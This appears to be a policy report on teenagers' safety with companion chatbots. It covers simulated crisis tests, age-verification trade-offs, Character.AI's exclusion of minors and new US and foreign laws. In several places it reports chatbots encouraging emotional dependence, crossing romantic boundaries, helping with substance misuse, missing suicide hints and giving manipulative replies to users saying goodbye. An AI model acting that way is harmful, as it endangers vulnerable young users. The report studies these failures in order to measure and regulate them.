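|---|---|---|
| Encouraging or not addressing emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Not responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

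A one-paragraph instruction can apparently stop a model from flirting, but it can't make the model better at recognising a hint. With the instruction, failure rates ranged from 7.5% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 43.6% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, so a company's choice of model matters at least as much as the instructions it gives.

The overall rates overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong, because the researchers counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a situation if it failed in any of about nine versions of that situation. In the conversations that compared accepting help with declining it, failure rates without the instruction were only 20% to 24%. The researchers also connected to the models directly, so their results leave out any filters, pop-ups or alerts in the companies' apps.

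Common Sense Media put more than 4,000 prompts to ChatGPT, first in July and early August 2026 and again after the launch of the teenage version. ChatGPT for Teens refused explicit sexual role-play, but it missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers thought necessary. It also fell below their 95% standard on three of the five most severe harms, and some protections were weaker than before the launch. The charity has interests on both sides, because it campaigns for restrictions on these products and its institute takes money from some of the companies it evaluates. The comparison is still valuable because it shows that a release advertised as safer can make some answers worse.

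### What a good answer is

Many safety tests count a refusal as a success because it contains nothing dangerous. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"* (2026), Cha, Shukla and colleagues interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and other practitioners in July and August 2025 about chatbots' replies to young people in trouble. Practitioners described bare refusals as dismissive and potentially harmful. One said that a child who had always heard that they had nobody to lean on would take a refusal as proof.

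Giving a hotline number can fail too. In one scenario, a 14-year-old wanted gift ideas for a 33-year-old partner. A practitioner said this child would never call a sexual assault line, because the name implies violence and the child doesn't see the relationship that way. Another reply correctly explained that school staff must report abuse, which might scare a child out of talking to them. The practitioners valued hotlines as part of an answer, but also wanted chatbots to ask questions before giving advice, keep replies short and put the most useful person to contact first. Most thought the chatbot's role was to lead the young person to human help.

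One practitioner approved of a reply that told a child to speak to their mother, while another thought it could be very dangerous in that child's situation. A chatbot therefore can't follow the same script for every child. Cha and colleagues propose judging a reply by whether it leaves the young person better or worse off. This is a sensible standard, but it is much harder to score than whether the chatbot refused.

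When Ada's character wants to follow the fog, a good reply would drop Wren's voice, explain in a sentence that the chatbot has paused the story because the line might be about Ada herself, and ask whether it is. If she is only writing, she loses a few seconds. If she means it, the next reply should ask whether she is in danger now and help her choose someone to tell. If she refuses to tell her parents, the chatbot could ask about an aunt or a teacher, and still give her a crisis line in case she needs it that night.

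Recognising the danger is only a small part of responding safely. In Liao and colleagues' test, Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them. Mock and colleagues found that 66% of replies failed when the model's reasoning had missed the risk, 58% failed when it had recognised the risk but not planned every necessary step, and 14% failed when it had planned them all. Some of this difference may arise because some cases are easier both to plan for and to answer.

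When models deliberately skipped a step, it was almost always because the teenager had refused help. The scoring may be too strict in these cases. One practitioner in Cha and colleagues' study preferred a reply that left room for further conversation to one that pushed advice on a child who just wanted to be heard. Asking about the aunt respects the refusal without giving up, but a model that kept asking would soon sound mechanical.

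### What simulated teenagers can and cannot show

The main advantage of simulating these conversations is that no real child took part, since it would be unethical to test 25 chatbots on suicidal teenagers. Simulation also lets researchers change one thing at a time, as Mock and colleagues did when they gave the same simulated teenager two different answers.

But these tests depend on how realistically adults and software imitate teenagers. Clark typed the teenagers' messages, and adult researchers from ParentsTogether Action (2025) spent 50 hours talking to Character.AI's characters. Most of the larger studies used language models instead. Clinicians rated the simulator that Mock and colleagues chose as very realistic in 7 of 12 assessments and mostly realistic in the other 5, but no adolescents checked it. Teenagers may talk differently to a chatbot character than they do to clinicians.

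The tests could overstate or understate the danger. Clark pressed each chatbot for a clear answer and praised it for being supportive, which probably produced more endorsements than an ordinary chat would. Liao and colleagues chose 20 turns because most of their trial conversations had reached a natural end by about 15, but a teenager may talk to one character for months and build up a shared history that test accounts lack. That history can change how a safeguard behaves, as it did with the ChatGPT alerts that depended on weeks of earlier chats.

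Language models also did most of the scoring. In Mock and colleagues' study, the scoring model matched the clinicians' majority judgement in 91% of checks, but most of those checks concerned whether a criterion applied. Agreement on whether a reply was good enough was only 0.66, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The six experts in Liao and colleagues' study reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but not the scores for individual replies.

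The main limitation of simulated tests is that they don't measure how a reply affects a real user. A girl may get a useless answer and still confide in her sister the next morning, or get an excellent one and ignore it. Only studies of real users, such as the trials of short exercises that Schleider and Morris cite, can measure these effects. Simulated tests can still show that a product is defective before anyone gets hurt, provided someone repeats them when the product changes. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues want independent testers to repeat the tests after every major update and publish the results.

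### The product nobody has tested

None of these studies covers a role-play platform with the best protections now available. Researchers could build one by running characters like Wren on a strong model, with instructions for teenage users and a second model that checks the whole conversation for signs of distress. They would then need to test it on two sets of stories, one with real cries for help hidden in the fiction and one with stories that are simply dark. They would have to report both missed crises and needless interruptions, because a system that interrupted every dark story would catch every hidden crisis but be useless for fiction.

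The type of interruption would affect how many false alarms users tolerate. If a filter blocks the story, even one mistake in 20 may drive a keen writer to another app. A one-line question is less annoying, so the company could ask it on weaker evidence and catch more real cases. But teenagers might learn to dismiss the question without reading it, which a test with simulated users could not detect.

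Such a platform would also cost more to run, because a second model would have to read every conversation, and Character.AI could not cover its costs even without one. A character could also pass a crisis test and still cause the slower harm that worries supporters of a ban, in which a user like Ada comes to depend on it and talks to no one else. In Mock and colleagues' study, the teenage instruction removed most of the outright failures on emotional dependence, but 67% of responses then only partly met the standard.

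## Checking ages and shutting minors out

When Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025, it had to work out which users were minors, including those who had said they were adults. The more reliable methods require adults to give up more privacy so that a company can recognise children.

### Four ways to establish a user's age

The least intrusive method is to ask for a birthdate, but this stops only those who answer honestly. Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, warned in a guide to Character.AI that users could easily enter a fake age. The ban gave minors a stronger reason to do so, because a 15-year-old who entered her real birthdate used to get a more restricted version of the app and now can't chat at all. The number of accounts registered to minors could therefore fall even if no minors left.

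Age prediction is software that infers a user's likely age from behaviour or conversation. techyes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*, a repost of a news report, describes Character.AI's model, which uses the kind of characters someone chooses, along with other data from the site or from third parties. Adults misclassified as minors can appeal to Persona, an outside company that checks identities. Most users don't have to do anything, but the company has to analyse everyone's choices and keep an estimate of each person's age.

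One research project gives some idea of how well software can identify teenagers from their writing. Namvarpour and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to pick out Reddit posts whose writers were probably 13 to 17. In a check of 1,000 posts, it found 74% of those labelled as written by teenagers, and 95% of the posts it picked had that label. The writers' real ages were unknown, so these figures only measure how well the model matched the labels.

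Estimating users' ages from what they write would probably be harder on role-play platforms than on Reddit. Reddit users often write about their own lives, and mentions of exams or strict parents can reveal their age. On a role-play platform, a 40-year-old can play a schoolgirl and a 15-year-old can play a sea captain, so the characters users play or like reveal little about their age.

Facial age estimation estimates a person's age from a selfie, usually without identifying them. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024), the US standards agency NIST found that the average error on a set of visa photos had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. Newer programs may be more accurate. An error of three years can make a 16-year-old pass for an adult, though a 10-year-old would still be classed as a minor.

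A company can compensate for such errors by requiring an estimated age above 18. The table shows roughly what would happen if a program's errors averaged three years and followed a bell curve.

| Estimated age needed to pass | 16-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 30% | 14% |
| 21 | 9% | 40% |
| 25 | 1% | 79% |

Real errors for teenagers may be smaller, or may be consistently too high or too low. But a pass mark of 25 would send most young adults to a further check, which is a serious drawback if many of a platform's adult users are in their early twenties. The method also intrudes on privacy because it needs a picture of the user's face. Software can analyse the picture on the user's phone or delete it straight afterwards, though users have little way to confirm this.

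An identity document is the best evidence of age, but only for the person named on it. A teenager might borrow an older brother's licence, and even comparing the document with a selfie doesn't show who will use the account later. Checking documents is also the most intrusive method, because it can connect someone's legal name to conversations they would not want anyone to read. One companion user interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) supported age limits but opposed OpenAI's planned use of Persona, calling the practice of attaching names and birth dates to accounts "unnecessary and violative of privacy." An outside checker can reduce the risk by telling the app only whether the user is over 18, but then users have to trust the checker as well as the app.

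### What the errors add up to

In October 2025 Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, and fewer than 10% gave an age under 18. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, a news report reposted by aggregoctt, attributes these figures to Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time. Suppose that exactly 10% of a platform's 20 million users are minors, and that its age check catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of adults. The second column below applies the error rates of the Reddit classifier, which wrongly flagged about 1.6% of the other posts, as calculated from its published accuracy scores.

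| | Illustrative check | Reddit classifier's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Minors caught | 1,800,000 | 1,480,000 |
| Minors missed | 200,000 | 520,000 |
| Adults flagged by mistake | 900,000 | about 290,000 |
| Adults as a share of everyone flagged | 33% | 16% |

Neither result is clearly better. The second check spares about 600,000 adults the trouble of proving their age, but lets another 320,000 minors through.

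The example also makes the check look more accurate than it is, because it includes minors who give their real age and don't need to be checked. If instead 2 million users have said they are under 18, and 1 million of the other 18 million are minors lying about their age, the same check would correctly flag 900,000 minors and wrongly flag 850,000 adults. Nearly half of the people it flagged would be adults.

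This is why a company might predict everyone's age first and ask only those it doubts to show their face or a document. In the original example, 17.1 million adults would not have to show either. If a quarter of the 900,000 flagged adults left instead of proving their age, the company would lose 225,000 adult customers, which is about 1% of its users and far fewer than the number of minors it would turn away.

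The minors whom age checks miss would probably be mostly 16 and 17, since they look and behave more like adults. That is somewhat reassuring if younger children are at greater risk, but Character.AI's critics also worry about 17-year-olds.

### How Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI announced on October 29, 2025, that it would remove open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower the limit, according to Nolan's (2025) *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The average daily use reported by the company was two hours or less, so at first the limit would have affected mainly heavy users. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reported that the phase-out began in the United States on November 24 and then moved to other countries.

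The company said regulators had asked how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly." Futurism's *Scratch That* noted that the announcement did not mention the families' lawsuits. Anand denied that the company was responding to specific safety concerns. In a Mashable interview reposted by ccstartup, he called the ban "the right thing to do" while the long-term effects on teenagers remained unknown. He said user backlash would not change it.

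By giving that reason, the company came close to accepting the argument for keeping minors out. But outside pressure probably mattered at least as much. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating seven companies over chatbots' effects on children, and senators had introduced the GUARD Act that same week. BBC News' *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* reports that the head of the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity set up in memory of a 14-year-old who took her own life, said Character.AI seemed to be acting before regulators forced it to. The ban may also have lost the company fewer users than it would have a year earlier, because Dataconomy reports that use by under-18s had already fallen after earlier restrictions.

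People on the families' side disagreed about how much the ban would achieve. Matthew Bergman, one of their lawyers, said that in 30 years of litigation he had never seen a company take responsibility in this way. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, called the age-checking plan "meaningless without transparency" about how it would work. Meetali Jain, another lawyer for families, objected that the ban did not change the company's incentives and left adults exposed to the same manipulative design. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) quotes all three.

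The main substitute for chat is Stories, which the company launched on the day it removed chat. Engadget's *Character.ai launches guided Stories format after banning teens from its chatbots* compares it to a choose-your-own-adventure game. A player picks two or three characters and a genre, writes a premise or has the software generate one, and steers the plot by choosing among branches. Minors can also make images, within safety limits, and reread old chats, according to eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

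In Stories, Ada could still send Captain Wren out into the fog, but she could no longer type that her parents were separating and have him answer. That removes most of what might make her depend on him, along with some of what she liked about writing with him and any chance that the software would detect that she was in trouble. Stories does less to prevent unsuitable content. ParentsTogether, a campaign group, found cartoon characters acting out disturbing scenes in some stories.

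### Meta and other platforms

Meta followed in January 2026, announcing that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had built a new version with parental controls. The suspension applied to accounts with a teenager's birthdate and to accounts that Meta's age-prediction software classified as belonging to a teenager. Teenagers could still use Meta AI, the company's general assistant.

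The suspension was a larger change than the parental controls Meta had planned three months earlier. Nolan reported in October 2025 that parents would be able to block characters and see summaries of the topics their children discussed with AI. Those controls would protect only children whose parents used them, while the suspension covers everyone Meta recognises as a teenager.

With ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI restricts teenagers instead of excluding them, so its mistakes about age disrupt adults less. An adult misclassified as a teenager gets a more cautious assistant on ChatGPT but loses the chats they came for on Character.AI. A company that restricts minors can therefore flag doubtful cases as minors more readily than one that excludes them. However, even the teenagers it correctly identifies are still exposed to any faults in the restricted version.

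Replika and Nomi also exclude minors, but their age gates are weak. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) cites a news report that several platforms in China tightened limits on minors' access after new national rules took effect.

### What 40 attorneys general wanted from a buyer

Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general notified the court of safety and privacy problems that they wanted any sale to address. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) gives the fullest account of their notice. According to the notice, company records listed more than 2.1 million American accounts registered to minors. That count includes every such account created by March 2025, so it doesn't show how many minors were still using the app when the ban began. The attorneys general argued that the company had not checked ages adequately between 2022 and 2025 and had probably recorded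 a significant amount of minors' data as adults'.

They raised three objections to the ban itself. It covers only the minors whom the company correctly identifies, and users can get around it. It doesn't cover Stories. And because the ban is voluntary, a buyer could lift it even if the age checks worked well. The average user lost the company money, so a buyer might not want to lift the ban, but one trying to show growth might be tempted.

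The states wanted a buyer to keep restrictions on minors' open-ended chats and to check ages by more than a typed birthdate. They also asked for crisis safeguards, the removal of characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and an end to misleading claims about safety or about whether characters are human. Users would be able to delete their data before a sale, and the buyer could train models on chats only in ways that users or their parents had validly agreed to.

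The condition on age checks, as Bot Mutiny describes it, sets no minimum accuracy. The prediction model that Character.AI announced in 2025 might therefore satisfy the condition even if the model missed a quarter of minors. A stricter condition would cap the share of minors the check may miss and require an outside body to measure that share.

The notice did not oblige anyone to do these things. It was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection, and the states had tried and failed to agree on terms with the company before the bankruptcy. The states reserved the right to ask for a consumer privacy ombudsman, who would advise the court on the transfer of users' data. But Bot Mutiny points out that this safeguard applies only where a company promised not to transfer that data, and Character.AI's policy allows such transfers. As of mid-October, the court had not ruled on the requests, according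 to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026).

By November 24 the coalition had grown to 42 and opposed the sale outright. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (California Attorney General, 2026) objected that the proposed terms included the chats of the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors, with no safeguards. The terms announced in December exclude those accounts, which suggests the pressure had some effect.

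### What excluded teenagers did next

A teenager who lost access to open-ended chat could move to another app, claim to be an adult, grieve for a character, or lose interest. There is little evidence on any of these reactions, and it overrepresents grief because people who are upset are more likely to post about it.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Namvarpour et al., 2026), a study of posts in five Reddit communities, calls the ban much needed but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell." Some posters said they had lost a way of coping or wished for more time to adjust, and one quit over a face check. These reactions are believable, and Jain warned in 2025 that suddenly cutting off young users who had become dependent might harm them. But a few posts can't show how many excluded teenagers felt this way.

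Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such reactions in *Disrupted Companionship*. They list the ban among 30 events, such as shutdowns and new models, in which a company ended or changed people's relationships with AI companions. For 19 of these events, they used software to classify posts and comments in the affected Reddit communities from 90 days before to 14 days after. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose on average as soon as a disruption began. Expressions of suicidal thoughts rose more when users lost a feature that had supported the relationship.

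The averages don't isolate the ban's effect, and most of the people posting may have been adults. The averages also describe communities rather than individuals. If upset users post more after a disruption while contented ones stay quiet, the share of distressed posts rises even if nobody feels worse. Two weeks is also too short to distinguish temporary distress from lasting harm.

Practical help and advance warning may make an exclusion less painful. Do and colleagues found that users' immediate reactions tended to be worse when a company offered no practical help with the change, such as a way to export their conversations. They also cite an experiment in which warning people before ending an interaction with an AI reduced their sense of loss. Character.AI gave minors four weeks' notice and let them continue to read their old chats, which is more than many companies have done.

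Keeping the old chats may also have made it easier to move to another app. A teenager who had saved Captain Wren's description could paste it into a new app in a minute, along with a summary of their adventures. The new model might play him differently, but he would be recognisable. When an app called Soulmate closed, many of the 58 users in a survey that Do and colleagues describe tried to recreate their companions elsewhere. The survey doesn't show how many excluded teenagers did the same.

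The evidence that teenagers lied about their age is even weaker. Blake and colleagues say that young people still get into Character.AI, but call this anecdotal. One person interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, who worked with teenagers, was sure they would find a way. A teenager who succeeds also gets the adult version of the app, without the protections the company had added for minors. Teenagers who lost interest are the hardest to find, because people rarely post about an app they no longer think about.

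Whether the ban made teenagers safer depends on how many stopped using character chat and how risky it was for those who carried on, either on another app or as supposed adults. If half carried on, total harm would fall unless what they used instead was at least twice as risky as the old teenage version. If 80% carried on, a service only a quarter riskier would cancel the benefit. In an audit by De Freitas and colleagues, PolyBuzz and Talkie gave manipulative replies to farewells about twice as often as Character.AI, though that is only one kind of risk. The calculation leaves out anything that the teenagers who stopped had gained from chatting.

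Researchers could answer much of this with device logs like those of Maheux and colleagues, collected from the summer of 2025 to the following spring. For each child who had used Character.AI, they could see whether time on PolyBuzz, Talkie or ChatGPT rose after the ban, and whether total time on such apps fell. Those logs count time spent typing, which would help distinguish children who were still chatting from those playing Stories. Researchers would also need to record website visits.

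Character.AI's records could show how often someone lost an under-18 account and then opened an adult one on the same device. Appeals to Persona would show how many of those who appealed were adults, but not how many minors the check had missed. To estimate that number, the company would have to ask a random sample of the users it had classed as adults for stronger proof of age, and some would refuse.

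Researchers could also use the order of the phase-out to study displacement. If teenagers in the United States lost access to chat several days before those in other countries, researchers could compare sign-ups to rival apps in the United States and elsewhere during those days. A jump in the United States alone, followed by similar jumps in other countries as their bans began, would be hard to explain unless teenagers were moving to the rival apps.

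## What the law requires, and of which products

Character.AI and Meta chose to stop minors' open-ended chats with characters, and either company could reverse its decision. Legislatures, mostly in American states, are now passing laws that would bind every company. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and 16 states that had passed one by the end of July. California and New York have since gone further than most. Both states hold the company that offers the chatbot to the user responsible, not the supplier of the underlying model or parents. Their laws differ in what that company must do and which chatbots they cover.

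### California's two laws

California's first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since January 2026. It requires a company to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. The company must also have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users to crisis services. If the company knows a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexual images. A teenager who chats for 75 minutes a day, the average that Character.AI once reported, would not reach the break reminder.

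Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same year. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom objected that this could amount to a ban for minors. His objection had merit. A language model's output is partly random, so no company can prove that its chatbot is incapable of a harmful reply.

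On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. CalMatters reports that it was one of 13 bills on children's online safety that he signed that day. Another of the bills puts a four-year moratorium on AI chatbot toys for under-16s.

Adam's Law avoids the problem with the vetoed bill by requiring reasonable measures instead of perfect results. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, which requires a company that admits minors to assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially changed chatbot. The company must try to prevent the chatbot from simulating romance, claiming to have emotions, discouraging breaks or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. It must also switch off notifications and memory of earlier conversations by default, and limit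 chat to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

If a chatbot detects a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the company can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. CalMatters reported that companies will have to alert parents in such cases, but the law doesn't require this if they provide the crisis line. A company must try to tell a parent if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. It must also keep the relevant records for at least three years, which would preserve the kind of evidence that may disappear in Character.AI's bankruptcy.

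Adam's Law repeals the parts of SB 243 that apply to known minors, apparently from January 2027, but most of its own protections don't begin until July 1. For those six months, California would have no rule requiring break reminders for children. The practical effect may be small, because companies have little reason to remove the reminders for half a year.

A company that excludes minors escapes most of the law's duties, although it still has to establish users' ages and publish how it does so. Excluding minors may be cheaper for a company that is short of money. Independent audits begin in 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. Character.AI's best month implied annual revenue of about $64 million, and Chai earned about $40 million. The first audits will therefore mainly cover large general assistants, most of which did better in safety tests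 than companion apps.

### New York's ban on features

New York already had a companion law, which took effect in November 2025. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul wrote to AI companies to remind them of it. The legislature passed a much stricter bill, S 9051, in June 2026. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reported that Hochul signed it on October 28 and that it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

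The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features" that companies may not provide to minors. Some resemble those on California's list, such as sexually explicit content and encouragement to hide conversations from adults. Others cover ordinary conversation with minors, so a chatbot may not suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human or alive, express personal opinions, flatter the user, or ask unprompted questions about the user's emotions.

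| | SB 243 | Adam's Law | S 9051 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs, including by sustaining a relationship | Same definition | Generative AI that gives ongoing, adaptive replies in ordinary language |
| Main duty | Suicide protocol and notices | Risk assessment, default limits and reasonable measures against 14 kinds of behaviour | Keep 12 kinds of feature from minors |
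| Age rule | Extra duties for users the company knows are minors | Use an age signal from the device or app store, or protect everyone | Check age before providing a listed feature; a typed adult birthdate is not enough |
| Enforcer | Injured users | Public prosecutors; harmed children and their parents | State attorney general |
| Penalty | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $5,000 per affected child for negligence or $15,000 for intent; actual damages in private suits | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages and possible destruction of data and algorithms |
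| Start | January 2026 | Age rule apparently January 2027; most duties July 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

New York's law allows a company to provide the listed features only after it has used an approved method to check the user's age, so an app that checks nobody would have to remove the features for everyone. Without this requirement, the law would reward companies for not asking about age, because it defines a protected minor as someone the company actually knows to be under 18.

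New York's law also has no general defence for a company that took reasonable measures. Suppose a chatbot flatters a minor in one reply out of 10,000, and minors in New York receive a million replies a day. Those 100 flattering replies could bring penalties of up to $2.5 million a day if each counts as a violation. The company could argue that the law bans design features and that a rare mistake doesn't qualify as one. The text doesn't make clear how a court should count violations.

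### A role-play app, a general assistant and a game character

The two states' laws differ widely in how they would treat Captain Wren, though both class his app as a companion chatbot. In California, a 15-year-old could still write stories with him if the company removed romance, kept to the time limits and met its other duties. He could still be gruff and make puns, but a line about how much he misses his late wife might count as claiming to have emotions.

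In New York, a chatbot could hardly play Wren for a known minor, because Wren is a fictional human and the chatbot speaks as him. It could probably still narrate a story about a lighthouse keeper, since the ban concerns what the chatbot suggests about itself. The law would then allow something like Character.AI's Stories, but not the kind of conversation in which Wren takes Ada's sandwich and answers her.

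A general assistant with memory is a harder case in California, where the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not what its maker intended. ZwillGen, a law firm, concludes that SB 243 probably covers most general-purpose language models, since users can prompt them to act like people over many turns. Adam's Law uses the same definition, so if ZwillGen is right, a girl who revises chemistry with ChatGPT for two hours will reach her daily limit unless a parent has linked an account and raised it. New York's definition doesn't mention social needs, so it covers the assistant more clearly.

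A third case is a fantasy game with a blacksmith whose lines come from a language model. California exempts the character if it can talk only about the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. It loses the exemption if it can also discuss a player's troubles at school. New York's S 9051 exempts customer service and narrow research or technical tools, but not games. Read literally, it would bar the blacksmith from saying "I am tired" or "I think the king is a fool" to a 15-year-old. The attorney general may never sue over such lines, but a studio that kept them would be relying on that.

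| Product | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play app | Yes | Yes |
| General assistant with memory | Probably | Yes |
| Game character limited to the game | No | Probably, if AI generates the replies |
| Game character who will discuss anything | Probably | Yes |
| Game character with scripted lines | No | No |

Other states fall between these two. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 state companion bot laws demand of AI providers* found that most of the 12 laws it compared cover only chatbots that have humanlike features and sustain a relationship. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover chatbots that simulate human conversation, which includes nearly all chatbots. All of the 12 laws except Hawaii's exempt business uses or other narrow functions, such as a limited feature in a video game.

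Small differences in wording can change which products a law covers. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, New York's 2025 law refers to a chatbot's ability to retain user history and start conversations unprompted. SB 243 mentions neither, which makes it slightly broader. A company could more easily argue that an assistant that keeps no history falls outside the New York law than outside SB 243, even if a teenager confides in it every night.

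JCOTS argues that lawmakers should not try to distinguish companion chatbots from other chatbots used for companionship. The risks come from the language model and from design features such as sycophancy, and a general assistant can have both. Much of the evidence supports this, including Grok's poor result in the Singapore-led tests and the number of teenagers who confide in ChatGPT.

But chatbots don't necessarily all need the same rules. A limit on romance would barely affect a homework assistant, while a ban on remembering personal matters could make it much less useful. A legislature could apply crisis rules to every chatbot that minors use and apply time limits only to products that encourage long personal conversations. It would still need to define those products, but misclassifying a chatbot would matter less because the crisis rules would still apply to it.

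### Rules that could block a good response

Two of New York's bans could make a chatbot worse at recognising danger. One covers unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions that go beyond a direct response. If the software behind Captain Wren paused the story to ask whether Ada's line about the fog was about herself, it would be raising her feelings unprompted. The company could argue that her line prompted the question, but a cautious lawyer might advise sending only a helpline number.

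The other ban covers using information about a user's health or personal life from an earlier session, or from more than 12 hours before. A filter would be using this kind of information if it looked back at Ada's message about her failed exam to judge whether the line about the fog was serious. The ban makes sense as a limit on attachment, but unlike California's memory rule, it has no explicit exception for safety.

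The New York attorney general can write regulations to carry out the law and could use them to try to clarify both points. Until then, companies have to guess. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who says several categories are so broadly worded that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

### Who writes the exemptions

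Exemptions that look technical can decide whether a law applies to a company's main product. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes technology companies seeking such exemptions. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* reported that bills in six states closely resembled a recent Oregon law but added exemptions that would shield AI companies from liability in some circumstances. Google had intervened on at least three of the bills.

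Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance, which was pushing for a different bill in Hawaii, told Transformer that such laws would be "cementing the status quo", because legislators would believe they had fixed the problem. This fear is reasonable, because a broad definition can make a law look strict even when another clause, which few voters read, removes most of the consequences for breaking it.

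Similar wording does not prove improper influence, because states often copy one another's laws and advocates also write bills. The sponsor of New York's bill developed it with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, praised it as the work of lawmakers, the attorney general and advocates rather than of the industry it regulates.

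The industry is also divided. The California Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups opposed Adam's Law at the committee stage, according to an analysis by the California Legislature (2026). OpenAI supported the final version, even though Adam Raine had used its product. A company that already has a linked-account system and a teenage mode may find such a law easier to obey than a smaller rival would.

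### Congress, the White House and the FTC

The United States still has no federal equivalent of these laws. The GUARD Act, which a Senate committee approved in April, raises the same problem of definition as California's laws, but it would ban minors from the products it covers instead of setting a time limit. At the end of October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

President Trump has discouraged states from passing their own AI laws. JCOTS notes that his executive order made an exception for "child safety protections", and that several states focused on minors for this reason. Even so, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that White House officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to change their AI bills. Some people familiar with the talks described this as pressure to weaken or abandon the bills.

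In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children, approve characters and make money from engagement. The orders were for a study, so the FTC didn't need to suspect any company of breaking the law. The answers could show how often chatbots gave minors replies selected to keep them talking, if the FTC asks for that detail and publishes what it learns.

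### Rules in other countries

Australia's online safety codes, which took effect for companion chatbots in March 2026, require companies to keep minors from sexual content and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Companies may need to check ages to do this, and serious breaches can bring penalties of up to A$49.5 million. The codes do much less about children spending every evening with a friendly chatbot that follows the content rules.

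Britain's Online Safety Act was written mainly for services where users share content or search for it. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that this includes sites where people make and share chatbots. A role-play platform with a public catalogue is therefore covered, but a private companion like Replika could fall outside the Act if it has no shared content, web search or pornography. Ministers said in February 2026 that they would close this gap. The American approach is nearly the reverse, because it treats the private relationship as the reason to regulate.

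The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that manipulate people or exploit weaknesses due to age in ways that seriously distort their behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This could apply to a chatbot character that pressures a child not to end a conversation, but a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the actual or likely harm. Companies that breach the prohibition face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. The Act also requires companies to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious.

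China has most directly targeted the relationship between user and chatbot. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft measures covering services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would have required a guardian's consent before a minor used AI for emotional companionship, a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and a human to take over when a user spoke of suicide. National rules have since taken effect.

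### Objections, and how well the laws answer them

The most serious legal objection to these laws in the United States is that they violate free speech. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech and that children have a right to receive it. Role-play platforms can argue that a story told in conversation deserves the same protection. New York's law is especially vulnerable to this objection because most of its bans concern the words a chatbot produces, including opinions.

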